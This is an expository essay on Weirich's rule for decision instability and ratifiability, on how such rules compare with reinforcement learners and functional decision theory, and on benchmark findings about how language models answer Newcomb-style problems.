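Ellery Eells's reply to Weirich, *Weirich on decision instability* (1985), came out a year before Weirich stated the rule in full. Eells has a contrary intuition about a case like the Shell Game. Weirich answers it in only one sentence of a footnote, saying that intuitions like those about the Shell Game confirm the rule in that case, which leaves the two with conflicting intuitions.

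Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, gives an argument against choosing as Weirich recommends in cases like Death in Damascus. An agent can open a black box or a white one. If an almost perfect predictor foresaw black, the black box contains $2 and the white box $1,000,000. If the predictor foresaw white, the black box contains $1,000 and the white box $1. Neither option is ratifiable, since deciding on either gives the agent a reason to switch to the other. Weirich's rule therefore recommends black, which almost certainly pays $2, over white, which almost certainly pays $1.

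Schwarz points out that, as the agent reaches for the black box, she is almost certain that the white one contains a million dollars. She also knows that her choice can't affect the contents and that an adviser who had looked inside would tell her to open the white box. Schwarz thinks that opening the black box is as irrational as one-boxing. Deciding to open the white box would be irrational too, because she would then know that the black box contains much more. He concludes that a rational agent remains undecided.

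The second stage also leaves out how much the agent expects to lose by each choice. In this example, an agent who settles on black expects to miss out on $999,998, while one who settles on white expects to miss out on $999. The choice under Weirich's rule depends only on the extra dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett that does use this difference. For a choice between two options, they measure how much better or worse each option is than the other, supposing that the agent chooses it, and prefer the option with the higher score. White scores −999 and black scores −999,998, so they prefer white. With the Damascus payoffs used earlier, A scores −9 and B scores −10, so the two approaches agree there.

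Weirich's defender can reply that the larger sum is never available. An agent who opens the white box will almost certainly find $1 in it, however much she would have missed by opening the black one. Indecision doesn't help her either if the predictor also foresees which box an undecided agent will end up opening. Schwarz would like to count states of indecision as options, which would make one of them ratifiable. But he admits that one could ask what the agent should do if indecision carried a severe penalty, and Weirich designed his rule for agents in that position.

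### What Weirich kept

Weirich's later work retains the idea behind the first stage. In *Reasons and Incentives*, a chapter of his book *Equilibrium and Rationality* (1998), he argues that a rational decision must support itself but need not remove every incentive to switch. His example is a player of Matching Pennies who wants the two coins to match, cannot randomize, and faces an opponent who can replicate his reasoning. If the player plans to show heads, he has an incentive to show tails, but if he then planned to show tails, he would have a similar incentive to switch back. Weirich calls the pursuit of such incentives "cognitively" futile, because the player always has another incentive to pursue.

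Weirich applies the idea to game theory in his 1998 book. In the chapter *Equilibrium* (1998), he says he wants to revise the principles of both decision theory and game theory so that every ideal game has an equilibrium, much as he had wanted every finite decision problem to have a solution. He treats the choice among equilibria separately. *Strategic Equilibrium* (1998) allows that a player may have a good reason to switch to his part in a better equilibrium even when he has no sufficient incentive to leave the present one, but Weirich sets such reasons aside for simplicity. The 1988 rule had used backtracking expected utility for a similar purpose, to choose among the options that passed the first test.

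Weirich's 2004 book, *Realistic Decision Theory*, is mainly about agents who make mistakes and have limited powers of thought. In a review, Morton (2005) summarizes its central advice as maximizing utility after a reasonable effort to correct one's mistakes. The last chapters cover choices that change the agent's situation. According to Morton, Weirich requires agents to choose so that their later acts fit the values that result from their choices, and uses this requirement to justify treating Nash equilibria as solutions to games. Morton doubts that the book provides rules people can follow.

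In his encyclopedia entry, Weirich refers readers to the 2004 book for a method of choosing among several ratifiable strategies. He still defends evaluating each option in light of the information that realizing it would provide. But he also says that a deliberating agent should not adopt a backtracking supposition of her act, which is hard to reconcile with the second stage of the 1988 rule. The entry's discussion of decision instability does not mention that rule. He says that what to do when no option is ratifiable, or when several are, is an open problem.

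## Using such a rule in an AI system

No published work seems to apply Weirich's rule to AI, but related work on causal models and machine learning gives a fair idea of what that would involve. Besides its utilities, a system would need a causal model, a model of what its own choice reveals about earlier conditions, and a way to find the independence point, which is the only one of these without a worked-out method.

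A causal model is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability function for each variable given its direct causes. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* explains how to calculate with such models, using a method that Judea Pearl and others developed. To find what an action would bring about, one sets the action variable by hand and ignores whatever normally causes it:

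- P(x | do(a)) = Π P(x_i | pa_i), where the product covers every variable except the action, and pa_i are the direct causes of x_i

Only variables downstream of the action can then change, which is how the causal theorist's fixed past enters the calculation.

In a causal graph of the Shell Game, arrows would run from the agent's disposition to both the prediction and the choice, and from those two to the payoff. To find EU_C(B), the system updates on choosing C, then intervenes to set the choice to B. The update depends on the predictor's accuracy, so the system must know or estimate it.

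Treating the choice as news is only a shortcut, though. In the example of the happy childhood, it would also change the probability of the childhood, which Weirich's backtracking supposition should leave alone. To avoid this, the system needs a point at which to stop backtracking, and the graph doesn't supply one. The childhood and the disposition both cause the choice and the prediction, and the arrows don't show that the agent should remove one and keep the other. Weirich relies on intuition here, so a designer would have to mark the stopping point by hand. For a software agent, the program is a plausible stopping point, because a predictor who can read it doesn't need to know about anything earlier.

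Once the table of conditional causal expected utilities exists, the causal test takes little computation. With n options, the table has n² values. A program can draw an arrow from o to o' whenever o' is at least as good as o on the supposition that the agent chooses o. Standard algorithms can then sort the options into groups whose members can all reach one another along these arrows, in a number of steps roughly proportional to n². An option is opposed exactly when some option outside its group is better than it, on the supposition that the agent chooses it. For 1,000 options, the table has a million values, which a computer can process quickly.

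Filling in the table takes more computation, since each value is an average over all the possible states. The number of options can also grow quickly. If each option is a plan of 20 yes-or-no steps, there are about a million options and a trillion values.

Errors in the table are probably a bigger worry than its size. Suppose that in Three Shells, J pays $8.90 when the predictor foresaw K or L. The rule then permits K or L, either of which gets the system $9. If the system overestimates the $8.90 as $9.10, J opposes both, and the system takes J and gets $1. The 20-cent error costs it $8 because the causal test has strict priority. Even with a perfect table, a designer would have to accept the conflict with dominance that Rabinowicz pointed out.

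### Learning from rewards

A designer might instead let the system learn from experience which option has the best results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such learners when the environment responds to the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. In one example, other drivers may cut off a self-driving car more often if they know that cars of its type rarely take risks. An experiment in which one car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days would miss this effect, because other drivers would not know which days those were.

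Bell and colleagues studied agents that keep an estimate of each action's value, update it from the rewards they receive, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that if such an agent's policy settles and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. If some other action did better under the settled policy, the agent would eventually discover this and change its policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, although an agent that always took one box would earn more.

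These agents can randomize, unlike Weirich's, and the environment responds only to their probabilities. Bell and colleagues think this is realistic for AI, because software can at least act pseudo-randomly while its code reveals the probabilities. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. (They use "weakly ratifiable" in a different sense from Weirich. For them it means that all the actions a policy actually takes are equally good, so even one-boxing qualifies.)

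An agent may still fail to reach a ratifiable policy. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An "epsilon-greedy" learner can never settle on that, because it takes the action that currently looks best except for occasional random exploration. A "softmax" learner instead gives better-looking actions higher probabilities and gradually becomes less random. In a version where dying in Aleppo is less bad, softmax learners reliably found the ratifiable mixture of two thirds Aleppo and one third Damascus if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which softmax learners almost surely never settle, because what they learn near the only ratifiable policy pushes them away from it.

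The Shell Game shows how this differs from Weirich's rule. An agent that has settled on C gets 20. If it tries B while the predictor still expects C, it gets 200, so it starts to favor B. Its policy therefore can't settle on C, the option that Weirich's rule selects. It can settle on A and earn 1, provided that it explores less than about 0.9% of the time. If the predictor foresees each option as often as the agent chooses it, another ratifiable policy is to choose B two thirds of the time and C one third, which earns about 73. (The best mixture chooses B about 48% of the time and earns about 83, but it isn't ratifiable.)

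So a learner that never settles on C may do much worse than Weirich's agent or much better. It may even choose C almost all the time. Suppose the agent averages all its past rewards for each option. Each time it tries B while the predictor expects C, the reward of 200 raises B's average. Once the predictor expects B, it takes about 18 rewards of 10 to bring that average down to 20. If the agent explores less and less often, these episodes take up a shrinking share of its choices. Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies do not rule this out.

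One way around the limit is to evaluate whole policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that does this. Infra-Bayesianism is a framework for choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected value when there is no good basis for exact probabilities. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. Switching from always taking two boxes to always taking one raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy, and costs the agent $1. One-boxing is therefore better when 10(2α − 1) is more than 1, which means α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to one-boxing at that point.

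Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach is also optimal in Death in Damascus. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in these problems, so it had nothing to learn. Worst-case reasoning made no difference in Newcomb's problem, because with only one hypothesis it reduces to an ordinary expected value. The result depends on the agent scoring each policy together with the prediction that goes with it. Weirich's second stage does much the same for single options, and an agent that scored only fixed choices in the Shell Game would pick C too. But that agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it has no causal test to eliminate that option first.

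### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory, which researchers developed with AI in mind, has no such test either. Levinstein and Soares named a paper on the theory after Death in Damascus, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The theory tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision algorithm, wherever that algorithm or a prediction of it appears. As Arbital sets it out, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes:

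- Σ P(Q = π ▷ w) × U(w)

Here Q is the agent's algorithm, w is a possible outcome, and "▷" means the agent works out the probability of w by assuming that Q outputs π as a matter of logic.

With the Damascus payoffs used earlier, the agent picks A, because an accurate predictor will have foreseen whatever the algorithm outputs. The agent has no reason to reconsider, because it never holds the prediction fixed while imagining a different output. Weirich's rule also selects A, and both select B in the Nice Demon and C in the Shell Game.

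Functional decision theory differs from Weirich's rule in Newcomb's problem, where it recommends taking one box, the option that Weirich's rule eliminates. The two also differ in the variant of the Shell Game where B pays 50 if the predictor foresaw it, because functional decision theory selects B instead of C.

Arbital's main argument for functional decision theory is that its followers end up richer. It uses a case called Parfit's Hitchhiker to answer the charge that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrationality. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a person dying in the desert, and offers a ride to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver foresees that a causal theorist would have no reason to pay once in town, and leaves. The driver would also leave a follower of Weirich's rule, since refusing to pay is better by $1,000 whatever the driver has already done.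 A follower of functional decision theory pays and lives. The driver isn't rewarding irrationality, because no selfish person would rescue someone who won't pay.

This is a strong argument about what kind of agent to build, but a weaker one about what is rational for the agent once it is in town. Weirich's distinction between cultivating a disposition and acting on it applies here too. A designer, however, is choosing a disposition, and an AI system may be able to choose its own. A system that followed Weirich's rule and expected to meet Newcomb's predictor would have a causal reason to rewrite itself as a one-boxer beforehand. Arbital presents this kind of inconsistency as an objection to both causal and evidential decision theory, and it is why researchers interested in self-modifying agents looked for an alternative.

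Functional decision theory is also incomplete. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has fully defined "▷" or found a general method for building causal models that include logical facts. Existing versions cover special cases, such as an agent facing an exact copy of its own program. The dispute over Newcomb's problem isn't settled either. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that Newcomb scenarios with moderately accurate predictors are feasible, and that taking both boxes is rational in them.

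### What language models choose

Most of the evidence suggests that language models favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors reported that models with better scores on decision theory questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to take one box. In a smaller test in June 2025, every model took one box. The post *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes these findings and reports that models current in early 2026 also take one box, but that they smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem, where smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke.

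That pair of answers fits functional decision theory better than textbook evidential decision theory, which rules out smoking because it is evidence of cancer. Weirich's rule matches functional decision theory on smoking but not on the boxes.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes DTBench, which is now the main benchmark. It has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes. Random guessing would get 40% of the first group right, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so the best models understand how the standard theories apply.

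The attitude questions are harder to interpret. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that each answer carries a tag for evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. Anthropic found that more capable models gave answers more favorable to the evidential theory. But in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7, members of the benchmark's team say that evidential and functional decision theory nearly always agree on these questions. The trend therefore fits either theory. The review adds that Opus 4.7, when asked directly, says it does not endorse evidential decision theory.

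Stated attitudes may also differ from choices. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, as Weirich's rule would recommend, since defecting is better on either supposition. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%.

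The models' written reasoning suggests why they cooperated. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and most often assumed the other player would otherwise defect. Suppose each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A model that reasons this way expects a payoff of twice the score from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates when the score is above 50%. Other results fit this explanation less well. Three models also cooperated when the researchers said only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

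None of these tests would identify a model that reasons as Weirich recommends. Such a model would look like a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and like an evidential one in Death in Damascus. A better test would combine Newcomb's problem, the original Shell Game, and the version in which B pays 50 if predicted, with no randomizing in any of them. Weirich's rule selects both boxes in Newcomb's problem and C in both Shell Games. Evidential and functional decision theory select one box in Newcomb's problem, B in the modified Shell Game, and C in the original. A rule that requires ratifiable options selects A in the original Shell Game.
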